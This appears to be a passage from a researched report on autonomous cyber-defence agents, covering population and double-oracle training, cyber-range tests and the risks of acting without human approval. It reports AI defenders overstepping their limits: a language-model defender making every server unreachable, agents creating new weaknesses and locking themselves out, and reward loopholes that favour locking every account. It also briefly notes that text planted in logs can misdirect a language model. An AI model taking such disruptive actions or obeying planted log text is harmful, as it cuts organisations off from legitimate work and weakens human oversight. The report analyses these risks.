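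They also report that learning is unstable when attacker and defender change at the same time, because an action that worked against the opponent's earlier strategy may fail against its current one. They suggest updating the two sides in turn or training against a population of opponents.

### Training against a population

*PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) tested population training on a version of FlipIt, the game in which two players secretly retake a machine from each other. In each 100-step run, a player gains 1 point for every step it holds the machine, loses 2 for retaking it and loses 1 for checking who holds it.

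They trained defenders with PPO against five scripted attackers with different habits, such as striking at regular intervals, striking in bursts or checking before striking. They then tested most of the defenders on seven variants with different timing:

| Training method | Five training attackers | Seven new variants |
|---|---|---|
| A separate specialist for each attacker | 40.0 | Not reported |
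| One defender, one attacker after another | 23.2 | 14.2 |
| One defender, attackers in equal shares | 25.8 | 27.2 |
| One defender, more practice where it struggles to hold the machine 50% of the time | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| The same with a 70% target | 27.4 | 20.1 |

The specialists did best on familiar attackers, but a company would need to know which attacker it faced to choose the right one. Among the single defenders, training on a mixture of attackers worked better than training on them in sequence. The defender trained on the best mixture scored more than twice as high on the new variants as the one trained in sequence.

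The new variants, though, followed the same rules as the training attackers, with different intervals or burst lengths. Most of them attacked less often, which probably explains why the best defender scored slightly higher on them. The results also depended on how Cadet and colleagues weighted the population. Compared with equal shares, the 70% target gave the defender more control over the machine in training but a lower score on the new variants.

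Adding self-play made the defender worse against scripted opponents. Cadet and colleagues put earlier versions of the trained agent into the population and reduced the penalty for each check to 0.1. The agent learned to check constantly and retake the machine as soon as it lost control. Two such agents reached a stalemate when they played each other. A defender that prepares for a strong opponent may score lower against weak ones, as a min-max strategy does.

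### Double oracle, step by step

The PoolFlip population began with scripts that people had written. Double oracle lets training find the missing opponents. It repeats three steps:

1. Solve a small game in which each side can use only the strategies in its current collection.
2. Find each side's best response to the opponent's equilibrium mix, looking at all the strategies in the full game.
3. Add those responses to the collections and solve again. Stop when neither side has a better response to add.

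In the two-server game, suppose the defender's collection contains only "inspect the database route" and the attacker's only "attack the database". Attacking the mail server is a better response, so the attacker adds it. The attacker now always chooses the mail server, so the defender adds "inspect the mail route". With all four strategies included, the solution is the equilibrium from before, and neither side has another strategy to add.

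In this tiny game, the method ends up including every strategy, but in a large one it may need only a small fraction of them. It never discards a strategy, so the defender's mix has to account for any old attack that would still work, which keeps the method from cycling.

In a network simulator, each strategy is a whole trained policy, and reinforcement learning finds approximate best responses. Researchers call this version policy-space response oracles. It takes a lot of computation because it estimates the payoff of every attacker against every defender. With 14 policies on each side, that is 196 pairings, each requiring several simulated runs.

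Lanier and colleagues run fewer simulations by simulating only the pairings most likely to affect the equilibrium and predicting the payoffs of the others. On two artificial games with payoffs between 0 and 1, their method used 256 simulated runs to estimate payoffs, compared with 784 for simulating every pairing. In one game, its final exploitability was 0.024, compared with 0.036 for full simulation, a difference that could be chance. In the other, full simulation did better, with a final exploitability of 0.045 compared with 0.082 for their method.

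In *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025) used several competing learning methods to find each best response. Frazer-Nash Consultancy (2024) reports that BAE Systems used a similar framework to build a weighted mixture of defenders in the PrimAITE simulator, and found that this made the defenders less exploitable.

Large networks make best responses harder to find. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) uses a learned filter to pick out the devices that matter most at each step, only four in a network of 10,000. At that size, the average payoff per device was 0.010 with the filter and 0.006 without it. Each result comes from two training runs, and a higher average payoff doesn't show that the defender is less exploitable.

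### An equilibrium against Volt Typhoon

Lanier and Vorobeychik (2025), in *CyGym*, applied double oracle to a simulated network modelled on Volt Typhoon's targets. The network has Windows servers, three of them domain controllers, and the attacker holds 40% of the machines at the start. The defender gains points for completed work and loses them for compromised machines and for its own actions. These are the average payoffs when the attacker plays its equilibrium strategy:

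| Defence | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | −15 | 1,328 |
| None | −38 | 1,274 |
| Scan every 7 days, reset every 30 | −442 | 840 |

The equilibrium defender has the best payoff of the three, yet the attacker does slightly better against it than against no defence. The fixed schedule limits the attacker most, but its resets destroy a lot of work. When Lanier and Vorobeychik made the payoff penalty for defending high enough, the equilibrium defender stopped defending entirely.

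The algorithm maximises the payoffs it is given, so this isn't a failure of the algorithm. But a water utility worried about sabotage would probably assign a much larger penalty to a compromised domain controller, and should then expect a different equilibrium. The comparison also covers only a few simple alternatives for each side, so it can't rule out a better attack.

### What the guarantee covers

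Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium of the full game if every best response is exact. If the game is also zero-sum, the defender's equilibrium strategy limits its expected loss to the min-max value against every attacker strategy in the model, including those not seen in training. This guarantee is much stronger than a good score against a set of scripted attackers.

Learned best responses weaken this guarantee, because training may fail to find an attack that exists. In Potteiger and colleagues' results, the attacker trained on the CAGE 2 reward caused disruptions in 3% of steps against CardiffUni's defender, while an attacker found with the behaviour tree caused them in 66%. Someone who had tested the defender against only the first attacker might have called it robust. Measured exploitability is therefore a lower bound, which a better search could raise.

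An exact equilibrium of the estimated game can still be exploitable in the true game, by up to 0.10 if every estimated payoff is within 0.05 of the true one. Lanier and colleagues prove a tighter bound that weights each error by how often the opponent uses the strategy concerned, so a mistake about an attack that the attacker never chooses in the equilibrium doesn't affect the defender's side of the bound.

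As in the inspection game, the guarantee covers only the listed moves, so it no longer holds if the attacker has an unlisted exploit or an unlisted way to provoke the defender into shutting down its own machines. In Potteiger and colleagues' test, the graph policy lost 42 points per run to the behaviour-tree attacker with the original actions and 894 with the two new actions.

Further training repaired most of the damage. Potteiger and colleagues trained the graph policy against the new attacker and the two old scripts together:

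| Attacker | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour tree, new actions | −894 | −40 |
| B-line | −15 | −21 |
| Meander | −17 | −19 |

The small loss against the old scripts is acceptable. However, the test used the same attacker as training, so it covers only one round of the cycle in the two-server game. The next round would be to train a new attacker against the adapted defender. Potteiger and colleagues also designed the behaviour tree by hand and knew what the new actions were, whereas a company may learn of a new technique only after an intruder has used it.

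In the CyGym study, Lanier and Vorobeychik try to plan for such surprises. They give the attacker a secret exploit and the defender a probability for each exploit it might be. Once the attacker uses the exploit, the defender learns of it and can respond. The equilibrium defender again had the best payoff of the defences they compared, −32 against −108 for no defence. But the secret exploit still comes from a list the defender has, and on a real network the defender may not notice when an intruder uses it.

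## Do learned defenders work on real machines?

Most of the scores so far come from simulators, where a command takes effect on schedule and the designer decides what counts as an alert. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 25 specialists, identifies two gaps between a simulator and a working network.

The virtualisation gap is the difference between the real network and its imitation, including the imitation users and attackers. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) gives an example from CAGE 2, where further attempts to exploit a machine don't seem to alert the defender once the attacker has access to it, so a policy trained there can't learn that repeated attempts are a warning sign.

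The modelling gap comes from how the designer turns the network into a learning task, for example by choosing what the defender observes and how long a step lasts. People at the workshop complained about "magic" observations, such as a simulator output that directly shows whether a machine is compromised. Real monitoring tools can't detect this reliably, so a policy that depends on it will fail even if the imitation of the network is otherwise perfect.

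Running real software narrows the virtualisation gap, but it doesn't fix a badly chosen reward or unrealistic timing. In CAGE 2, each side takes one action per step for the whole network. On a real network, a scan may take seconds and a restoration much longer, while the users and the intruder carry on.

### Earlier tests on a handful of machines

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) found only a few earlier studies that both trained and tested learned defenders on realistic networks, and all of those studies used fewer than ten machines.

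In one study, Eider Iturbe and colleagues trained a defender directly on four virtual machines and a digital measurement system. The defender could take 13 types of action, including disabling machines and deleting files. The attacker was the network's only user, and the team doesn't mention false alarms. Two other teams used networks of four and five machines. Most of these defenders also relied on fixed lists of machines.

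Hammar and Stadler's cyber range, with 31 components, was larger, and a later one had 64 servers. But their defenders chose among a few responses that applied to the whole network, such as blocking all incoming traffic, rather than having to work out which of several dozen machines to disconnect.

### A two-hour attack on 37 machines

Nyberg and colleagues tested their defenders on that harder task in Crate, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range. They built a network of 37 virtual machines for an imaginary organisation that orders spare parts and pays salaries. The network had 16 office computers, plus servers for files, mail, payroll and other work.

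Simulated users exchanged emails, opened files and used internal websites. A simulated administrator occasionally ran commands on other machines through Remote Desktop or PsExec. This sort of activity makes an intruder like Volt Typhoon hard to spot.

The attacker was Lore, a tool that combines machine learning with handwritten rules to break into networks automatically. In its guided setting, Lore ignored machines that weren't on the fastest route to the payroll server. In its exploratory setting, it chose machines more randomly and could use more kinds of attack.

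Every 30 seconds, a program collected new alerts from Wazuh, a security monitoring tool, and matched them to steps in an attack graph. The defender could then switch off a machine, block its traffic to other parts of the network, or wait. It had no command to turn a machine back on or unblock its traffic.

The team compared four automated defenders. One did nothing, and another followed a simple rule of acting against any machine as soon as an alert about it matched an attack step. The other two used the same kind of graph-based policy, trained with PPO on 2 million simulated steps. Only one of these was trained in a simulator that added false alarms and missed attacks.

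The results come from 134 runs of two hours each, about 30 for each automated defender. Five people with experience in log analysis also did the task, using Wazuh's dashboard and a web form that offered the same two commands. These are the average returns with simulated users present:

| Defender | Exploring attacker | Guided attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −10,875 | −2,883 |
| Simple rule | −12,157 | −9,525 |
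| Learned | −14,270 | −13,205 |
| Learned with noisy training | −8,597 | −5,812 |
| Humans | −2,875 | −2,956 |

The policy trained with noise beat the simple rule against both attackers, but the other learned policy came last against both. Against the guided attacker, every automated defender did worse than no defence.

### Why doing nothing won

The scoring rule explains part of this. The network's designers rated each machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. In every 30-second step, the defender lost a machine's confidentiality and integrity points if Lore had gained control of it. The defender lost the availability points if it had switched the machine off, or half of them if it had blocked the machine's traffic.

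An office computer had ratings of 2, 5 and 5, so the defender lost 7 points per step once Lore controlled it, 5 if the defender switched it off and 2.5 if the defender blocked it. A defender that needlessly blocked one at the start would lose 600 points over the full 240 steps. Five such mistakes would lose it 3,000 points, more than a defender that never intervened lost to the guided attacker.

Splitting the losses against the guided attacker shows how expensive the mistakes were:

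| Defender | Loss from the attack | Loss from the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 |
| Simple rule | 1,479 | 8,046 |
| Learned | 1,435 | 11,770 |
| Learned with noisy training | 1,655 | 4,157 |
| Humans | 2,141 | 815 |

All three active defenders cut the damage from the attack by over 40%. But the learned policy trained without noise lost about 49 points per step through its own actions, equivalent to keeping ten office computers switched off for the entire two hours.

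Lore did more damage against the humans than against the automated defenders, but the humans scored better because they interrupted much less legitimate work. The dashboard may have helped the humans, since the automated defenders received only the alerts that the program had matched to attack steps.

The exploring attacker took over many more machines, so a defender could make more mistakes and still help. Even against this attacker, it is uncertain whether the policy trained with noise does better than doing nothing. Its lead of 2,278 points could be chance, because its returns had a standard deviation of 4,745 and each setting had only about eight runs. A similar lead in the runs without users makes chance less likely.

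### Eight false alarms for each type of attack step

To measure the false-alarm rate, Nyberg and colleagues ran the network without an attacker and counted every alert that matched an attack step. With users present, the average rate was 3.3% per attack step in each 30-second interval. Over two hours, that comes to:

240 × 0.033 ≈ 8 false alarms

The program looked for 11 types of attack step, so a run would have about 87 false alarms if the rate applies to each type. If the rate instead applies to each step on each machine, as it does in the team's simulator, a run would have roughly 2,000, because the simulated networks had about 260 of these steps on average.

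Without users the rate was still 1.7%, because software such as the mail server and Windows Defender also set off alerts. Some attack steps produced more false alarms than others, and the office computers had especially many.

Scores were much worse with users present. Against the guided attacker, the policy with noisy training lost 3,214 points without users and 5,812 with them, and the simple rule's loss doubled from 4,721 to 9,525. The attack itself also did more damage to the network defended by the simple rule when users were present, possibly because the defender could take only one action every 30 seconds and used some actions on false alarms while Lore kept moving.

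### What noisy training changed

*The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two policies were trained. For the noisy version, each attack step that hadn't happened had a 1% chance of appearing in the defender's observation at every time step, and each one that had happened had a 1% chance of being missing. With about 260 possible steps, the defender saw around three false steps at a time.

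Responding to every alert would soon have shut down much of the simulated network, so training favoured a policy that waited for better evidence. On the cyber range, this policy acted in 6% of its decisions, compared with 12% for the simple rule and 15% for the policy trained with perfect alerts. The policy trained with perfect alerts had learned to treat every alert as true. It also reacted to events on connected machines, so each false alarm had more chances to cause harm.

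The policy trained with noise was more cautious, which let the exploring attacker into the office network in some runs. It lost an average of 3,032 points against this attacker, compared with 1,815 for the other learned policy.

The same defenders' scores in the simulator show how much the noise mattered to the comparison:

| Defender | Simulator, perfect alerts | Simulator, noisy alerts |
|---|---|---|
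| Does nothing | −81,009 | −81,336 |
| Simple rule | −6,147 | −61,653 |
| Learned | −6,501 | −62,453 |
| Learned with noisy training | −9,614 | −60,355 |

With noisy alerts, the simulator ranked the three active defenders in the same order as tests on the cyber range, where the order held against both attackers, with and without users. With perfect alerts, the simulator almost reversed that order, so a team that tested only this way would have chosen the simple rule.

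The noisy simulator still understated the best policy's advantage over the simple rule. It put the policy only 2% ahead, while on the range with users the policy's losses were 29% to 39% lower than the rule's. It also overstated how bad it was to do nothing, because its attackers eventually reached far more of the network than the guided version of Lore did.

The noise rate in training was less than a third of the 3.3% measured with users. Training with more noise might have produced a better policy, but the team didn't test this. The simulator also spread false alarms evenly across the network, so the policy couldn't learn that an alert from an office computer was weaker evidence than one from a quiet server.

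### How far the result depends on the costs

Whether a defender is worth having depends heavily on how bad a compromise is compared with an interruption. Suppose every compromise cost k times as much and the defenders behaved as before. Against the guided attacker with users present, doing nothing would lose 2,883k points and the policy with noisy training would lose 1,655k + 4,157. These are equal when:

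k = 4,157 / (2,883 − 1,655) ≈ 3.4

The policy would therefore be worth using only if compromises were at least 3.4 times as harmful as the designers assumed, or about 1.25 times as harmful without users. Against the exploring attacker with users, the policy would still match doing nothing if compromises were 29% less harmful than they assumed.

An organisation worried about long-term espionage might well choose a weight above 3.4, because the harm from stolen files continues beyond two hours. But the calculation keeps the policy fixed, and a policy trained with that weight would probably behave differently.

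The human scores are also less certain than they appear in the table. Three people faced the guided attacker and scored −2,372, −3,497 and −2,999, so only one of them did better than taking no action. The other two faced the exploring attacker and scored −3,133 and −2,617. Five people are too few to establish how well analysts do in general, but each of them scored better than the average for any automated defender that took action against the same attacker.

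### Problems that the simulator didn't have

Nyberg and colleagues also list problems they had while setting up and running the tests. The first version of their blocking command cut a machine off from the rest of the network, including the monitoring servers, so the defender received no more alerts from that machine. The team changed the command to leave the monitoring connection open.

They also had to drop the action that removes a compromised user account, because Lore usually took over the root account and removing that account broke the machine. The simulated users could originally turn machines on, as real staff can, and they undid the defender's work by restarting machines it had switched off.

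Some commands never ran because Wazuh's queues were full. The defender treated them as successful, and it had no simple way to check because a machine that has been switched off can't send a confirmation.

The team also failed to install monitoring on the machine where Lore began, and nobody noticed until the tests were over. As a result, the defender couldn't see or remove the attacker's first foothold in any run. Because of another fault, the program never recognised connections to other parts of the network as an attack step, a miss rate of 100% compared with the 1% used in training.

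For several rounds, Lore malfunctioned and the team credited the defenders with stopping its attacks. The team discovered the fault only when they compared the results with those of a defender that did nothing. After that, they began each day with an undefended run to check that the attacks still worked.

### Training on the machines themselves

Training on real software from the start is one way to avoid a simulator's mistakes. This is slow, because each run happens in real time and a defender that learns by trial and error needs many runs.

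*FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) reduces the number of runs needed on real machines by having the program learn its own model of the network, so the designer doesn't have to write a simulator. The program collects some real experience, fits a model that predicts the result of each action, and trains on runs simulated by that model. It then collects more real experience to correct the model.

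Their network had eight machines running real services, including a database and two WordPress sites, with known security flaws and simulated users. The defender received new data every five seconds. It could isolate or reboot a machine, increase its logging, set up a decoy or wait. Eight copies of the network ran in parallel for three days, enough time for at most about 4,100 runs of 100 steps, compared with the 40,000 runs used to train Le and Stadler's CAGE 2 defender.

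Alerts can come from the attacker, from users or from the defender's own actions. A model that mixes these sources may wrongly attribute a change to the defender's action. FOE-Dreamer therefore keeps one set of numbers for what the defender's actions affect and another for background user activity. A third summarises the attacker's recent behaviour so that the policy can respond differently to different attackers.

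The test used two scripted attackers. The avoidant one abandoned a machine at the first sign of a decoy, while the enticed one carried on if the target seemed valuable. These are the average returns over five training runs:

| Defender | Avoidant attacker | Enticed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | −48 | −38 |
| Learned model without the separate parts | −78 | −58 |
| Rainbow, a standard learning method | −102 | −76 |
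| Handwritten rules | −138 | −88 |
| Acts at random | −152 | −242 |
| Does nothing | −178 | −285 |

About half of FOE-Dreamer's lead over Rainbow came from learning a model at all, and the rest came from separating the sources of change. On the real machines used for training, isolating a machine took less than a second and rebooting it took two to six seconds, so the defender learned to isolate when the choice otherwise made no difference.

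The comparison with Rainbow wasn't entirely equal. During training, FOE-Dreamer also learned to predict the attacker's next move, and the test network supplied the actual moves for it to learn from. A company under attack wouldn't have that information, although the finished policy doesn't need it. The defender also faced the same two attackers in training and testing.

Some of the defender's failures would annoy real staff. When it was unsure which attacker it faced, it sometimes alternated between isolating a machine and rebooting it. Against the enticed attacker, it occasionally used both of its decoys in the first 30 steps and had none left when the attacker moved on.

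Doing nothing was the worst choice here, although it was the best against Sweden's guided attacker. The two studies used different attackers and scoring rules, so this difference doesn't show that FOE-Dreamer handles false alarms better. Du and Kiekintveld also say that their network is not a production network, and that three days of training may not be enough on one.

### The UK's military test systems

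The UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme has tried learned defenders on equipment closer to what the British armed forces use. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funds the programme, which aims to produce defences for military platforms that may have no security specialist on board.

One of its projects tested a defender on a physical rig with sensors, a small robot, servers and laptops. During a real attack, the defender blocked connections from the compromised machines to their targets and left the rest of the network running. The project judged the defender's responses suitable at each of three stages of the attack. This is evidence that a learned policy can operate real equipment, but a single attack provides little evidence of how often the policy would interrupt legitimate work.

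The programme also tried to move a defender from its PrimAITE simulator to PalisAIDE, which uses virtual machines and physical hardware. Hicks and colleagues cite a report of some success, but the transfer took a great deal of engineering.

Frazer-Nash (2025), the consultancy leading development of the defenders, wrote in a February newsletter that several concepts were ready to support human defenders. The programme hopes to go further and reach "Full Auto" defence. In May, Frazer-Nash (2025) announced what it called a world-first demonstration of autonomous defence on a representative military industrial system.

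QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* describes a six-phase process for evaluating whether a learned defender is fit to use. Evaluators identify the main risks, estimate them and update the estimates as new evidence comes in. The company tried the process on defenders that another organisation had trained.

### Is anyone using one?

Rice and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that they knew of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. They also pointed to surveys that describe the field as still at the research stage. A company could still be using such a defender without announcing it.

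Companies that use playbooks already accept some automatic disruption, but they can limit a playbook to alerts that are rarely wrong. Nyberg and colleagues consider their approach far from practical for a real organisation, mainly because it is so sensitive to false alarms.

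## What goes wrong when a defender acts without human approval?

Companies already use security software that acts against intruders without human approval. Microsoft sells a feature called automatic attack disruption, which combines alerts from laptops, email and login systems and uses machine learning to work out which devices and accounts an attacker controls. It then cuts off the devices and disables the accounts. The customer's security team can reverse any of these actions.

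Such a team is *on the loop*, meaning it watches the software and can stop or undo its actions. A person *in the loop* must approve each action before it happens, which can prevent mistakes but gives the intruder more time.

### The case for acting first

At QNET, a direct-selling company, a user opened a malicious file that used a legitimate Windows tool to download more malware. According to Microsoft, two detectors raised alerts within the same second. The software took 102 seconds to select a response and had isolated the machine 128 seconds after the first alert, with no analyst involved. Microsoft sells the software and is describing a success, and nobody can know how far the intruder would have got while an analyst investigated.

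Armed forces and governments also worry about speed. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes an exercise in which an imaginary adversary's AI attacked Army networks faster than people could respond. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, told reporters that the Army will be "more behind than we believe" if AI only assists people, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in July 2026 that attackers can now do in minutes work that once took weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*.

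Waiting for better evidence also gives the attacker time. *BlueSTAR* (2026), which describes a multi-agent defence system, points out that the attacker has usually moved on by the time a defender is certain.

### Why defenders can't copy attackers

In September 2026, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers do. Martin (2026) reports his reasons in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

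A defender often can't tell whether its action worked. If nothing happens after it isolates a machine, it may have stopped an intruder, or there may never have been one. An attacker's software gets a clear signal, because an exploit either works or doesn't. A defender's mistakes can also do more harm than an attacker's. A failed attack may achieve nothing, while a bad patch can take down the VPN it was meant to protect. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

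Researchers can supply the missing signal on a cyber range, where they know which machines the attacker controls. But they can't remove the harm a mistake can do on a working network, so that part of Chismon's argument would still apply to a much better trained defender.

### One mistake on thousands of machines

False alarms shut down working systems on the Swedish cyber range, and they have done the same at real companies. Mechdyne's *Rapid response to security incident* reports that security tools reacted to an update to N-able's remote-management software by putting machines into network quarantine, which blocked nearly all their traffic. Staff couldn't browse the internet or reach any of their company's systems, and businesses around the world reported the same problem.

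At first, Mechdyne, an IT provider, couldn't tell whether this was a false alarm or the start of an attack through the software's supplier. An analyst asked to approve the quarantine would have faced the same uncertainty and might have approved it, but could have tried it on a few machines first.

The number of wrong isolations matters less than whether they happen at once. Suppose two defenders each protect 10,000 laptops, and both wrongly isolate an average of 100 a month. The first one's mistakes are scattered, so the help desk can handle them. The second makes none for 99 months, then misjudges a program that every laptop runs and isolates all 10,000 in an afternoon.

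In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software left machines restarting over and over. Security Innovation Lab's *CrowdStrike outage deep dive* (2024) explains that these machines couldn't download the fix, so many organisations had to repair them by hand. No automated defender chose to send the update, but one with the same reach could cause an outage on a similar scale with a single bad decision.

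### Provoking the defender

An attacker can also cause the mistake deliberately. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) tested this on Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, on a small network with 18 user accounts. Enriquez imitated an intruder typing commands under several accounts until the software classified the activity as an attack with high confidence. It then disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's, and nobody could use the domain, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026).

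Somebody really was behaving like an intruder, so these weren't ordinary false alarms. The software may have had a good reason to disable each account, but it gave too little weight to the effect of disabling them all, so a more accurate detector might make the same mistake. An intruder could exploit this to shut a company down or to lock out the administrators who would otherwise respond.

The result comes from one small test network. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute told CSO Online that the danger lies in leaving such tools unconfigured. Microsoft had no comment on the study, but it advises customers to keep the feature on because an attacker can do serious harm with a few more minutes of access.

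Enriquez also saw a milder version of the problem in a real organisation in 2025. After an employee entered a password on a fake website, Defender disabled the account and restricted logins on several devices. The organisation's analysts didn't realise Defender was doing this and thought an intruder was spreading through the network. They called in the security leadership before someone found the cause.

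### Tampering with the evidence

*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) considers an intruder who controls some of the log sources and can slightly alter, delay or replay their records. Without imitating a whole attack, the intruder can make ordinary activity look like one and lead the defender to isolate healthy machines.

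Their system tries to prevent this in four steps:

1. It learns from past records which events cause which others, so that it can disregard suspicious coincidences. Heavy network traffic with no program running to produce it would be one example.
2. It turns this causal model into a map of permitted steps, on which the defender can't go straight from a first alert to containment without collecting evidence.
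3. One policy, trained mainly to stop threats, proposes an action. Another, trained mainly to prevent needless disruption, challenges it.
4. If the policies disagree too much, or a score for the quality of the evidence is too low, a person decides.

The test used CICIoT2023, a set of laboratory records from internet-connected devices. The system caught 96.1% of attacks and flagged 1.8% of harmless records as attacks, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three existing detectors. The false-alarm rate rose to 21.2% without the policy that challenges proposals, and to 59.4% without the causal model.

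These results are for sorting records into attacks and harmless activity, and the defender didn't isolate any machines. Zhang and colleagues don't report separate figures for tampered logs, so the test is better evidence about ordinary false alarms than about ones an attacker provokes.

The reported rates also imply that about 85% of the test records were attacks, which is why 99.7% of the system's alarms were correct. If one record in 1,000 were an attack, only 5% of the alarms would be correct.

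### Locking every account

If the reward is badly chosen, a defender can score highest by locking every account. Suppose it loses 1 point for each account an intruder takes over and 0.1 points for each account it locks. In a company with 100 accounts, locking all of them loses 10 points. If the defender expects an intruder to take over 15 accounts otherwise, it will lock all 100.

Raising the penalty for each locked account helps, but doesn't fully solve the problem, because the reward still subtracts the same amount for each one. The hundredth lock does far more harm than the first, since a company can manage with one locked account but not with 100. The designer could add a large penalty for locking more than, say, five accounts at once, but has to think of this before the defender finds the loophole.

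The nearest example of reward gaming on real software is the language-model defender that made every server unreachable, which kept an attacker from capturing any flags. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues hadn't trained it with a reward, so this wasn't strictly reward gaming, but the defender would have scored perfectly if only captured flags counted.

### Unfamiliar situations

A trained policy has no built-in way of flagging an unfamiliar situation. Its probabilities for the available actions always add up to 100%, so it will select one of them even if its observations look nothing like those in training. For example, CardiffUni's winning CAGE 2 defender kept acting on rearranged networks even though it did far worse there.

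Language models can respond to a wider range of situations, partly because they can write their own commands, but this creates other risks. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) reports that defending agents on a cyber range repeatedly created new weaknesses. Some left passwords in plain text in temporary folders or applied firewall rules to the wrong network connection. One defender tightened the rules for remote logins without first setting up its own key, and locked itself out while the attack continued.

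The study recommends that defenders follow playbooks that people have checked in advance instead of improvising. But a playbook can't cover everything, and the same agents also found backdoors and destructive malware that were on the machines before the exercise. A language model wrote up each session from its logs, so some details may be unreliable.

Gijsen, Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks*, found a similar trade-off in software they modelled on the immune system. The software recovered effectively from repeated attacks on web applications, but they had to balance predictable behaviour with adaptation to different threats and applications.

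### When the intruder takes over the defender

A defender needs extensive access to do its job, which makes it a valuable target. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested one that had a map of the network, the administrator passwords and access to the monitoring tools. Volt Typhoon's intruders spent nine months working towards much of this at the water utility. An intruder who took over such a defender could get all of it immediately, and could also read or suppress the alerts about the break-in.

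Text planted in logs can misdirect a language model, so an intruder might not need to break into the defender's machine. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* quotes Wayne Sok, a US Army official, as saying that if adversaries attack vulnerable agents on the Army's network, "now we're exposed".

The evidence for this risk is mostly indirect, drawn from the access that test defenders had and from attacks on language models rather than from a documented takeover of a working defender. Studies of other failures often exclude this risk by assumption. Zhang and colleagues, for example, assume that the intruder can't alter the defender's code.

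### What is a 15-minute delay worth?

Suppose a tool raises an alert about one machine. The defender can isolate the machine immediately or wait 15 minutes for an analyst, who always makes the right decision. Acting immediately costs W if the machine is clean. Waiting costs L if an intruder is there and moves to another machine in the meantime, which happens with probability q. If the alert is real with probability p, acting immediately is cheaper on average when:

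(1 − p)W < pqL, which means p > W / (W + qL)

Assume that an hour of lost work costs $50 and a wrong isolation lasts four hours. Isolating a laptop stops one person from working, so W is $200. Isolating a central server stops 1,000 people, so W is $200,000. Assume also that an intruder who moves on adds $50,000 to the cost of the incident.

A fast intruder moves after an average of 29 minutes, the figure CrowdStrike gave for criminals. If the chance of a move is the same in every minute, the probability that this intruder moves within 15 minutes is 1 − e^(−15/29), or about 40%. For a slow intruder that moves at Volt Typhoon's pace in the water utility, four servers in nine months, the probability is about 0.015%.

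| Machine | Intruder | Isolate without approval if the alert is at least this likely to be real |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Fast | 1% |
| Laptop | Slow | 96% |
| Central server | Fast | 91% |

In the first row, the defender should act even if 99 of every 100 isolations are wrong. Those 99 mistakes cost $19,800 in lost work, slightly less than the $20,200 the company saves on average by acting immediately in the one real case. If the intruder is slow, the company should nearly always wait for the analyst.

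The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If it cost $5 million to let the slow intruder move, the 96% threshold would fall to 21%. If the server alert came at night and no analyst was available for eight hours, the 91% threshold would fall to 80%.

The formula also treats each alert as a separate event, so it doesn't apply when one faulty update affects every laptop or when an intruder sets off alerts deliberately. An intruder could very easily provoke a defender that acts on a 1% chance.

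### Who is using these defenders?

Commercial containment is already in use, while the most ambitious government projects are still plans or pilots:

| System | Status in late 2026 | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's automatic attack disruption | In use, with device isolation in preview | Acts without approval; staff can reverse its actions |
| US Army's Task Force Lexington | Agents work on the Army's network | People check their work and retrain them |
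| US Army's Project Griffin | Pilot | Automatic responses within limits that administrators set |
| UK's Cyber Shield | Plan | Agents would act within limits set by their owners, government bodies or regulators |

Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026. Its agents train in an isolated environment before people let them into the Army's network for narrow tasks. Eubank said in October that none of the agents had yet strayed and that the command planned to relax the restrictions gradually, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The article doesn't specify whether the agents can isolate machines or disable accounts.

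Project Griffin would go further. DefenseScoop reports that its agents would use readings from the Army's network sensors to carry out seven types of response, from placing temporary firewall blocks to fixing software flaws. They would act through existing security tools, including Microsoft Defender. Administrators could adjust the confidence threshold for each level of response, and the system would record all its actions. A master kill switch would stop pending high-level actions within seconds, and an undo function would reverse completed ones.

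These are requirements from the Army's request to companies, not test results. More than 100 companies or teams sent proposals, and in October the Army was about to announce two awards.

The NCSC is planning Cyber Shield with another government department. Its agents would find weaknesses and contain attacks across government networks and critical infrastructure, and could block malicious websites nationwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*. One wrong entry on a nationwide blocklist could cut the whole country off from a legitimate service. Security specialists told the magazine that old equipment would slow the project, and that weak passwords expose many organisations more than sophisticated AI attacks do. Chismon has acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defence safe enough to deploy.

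### Actions that a person can undo

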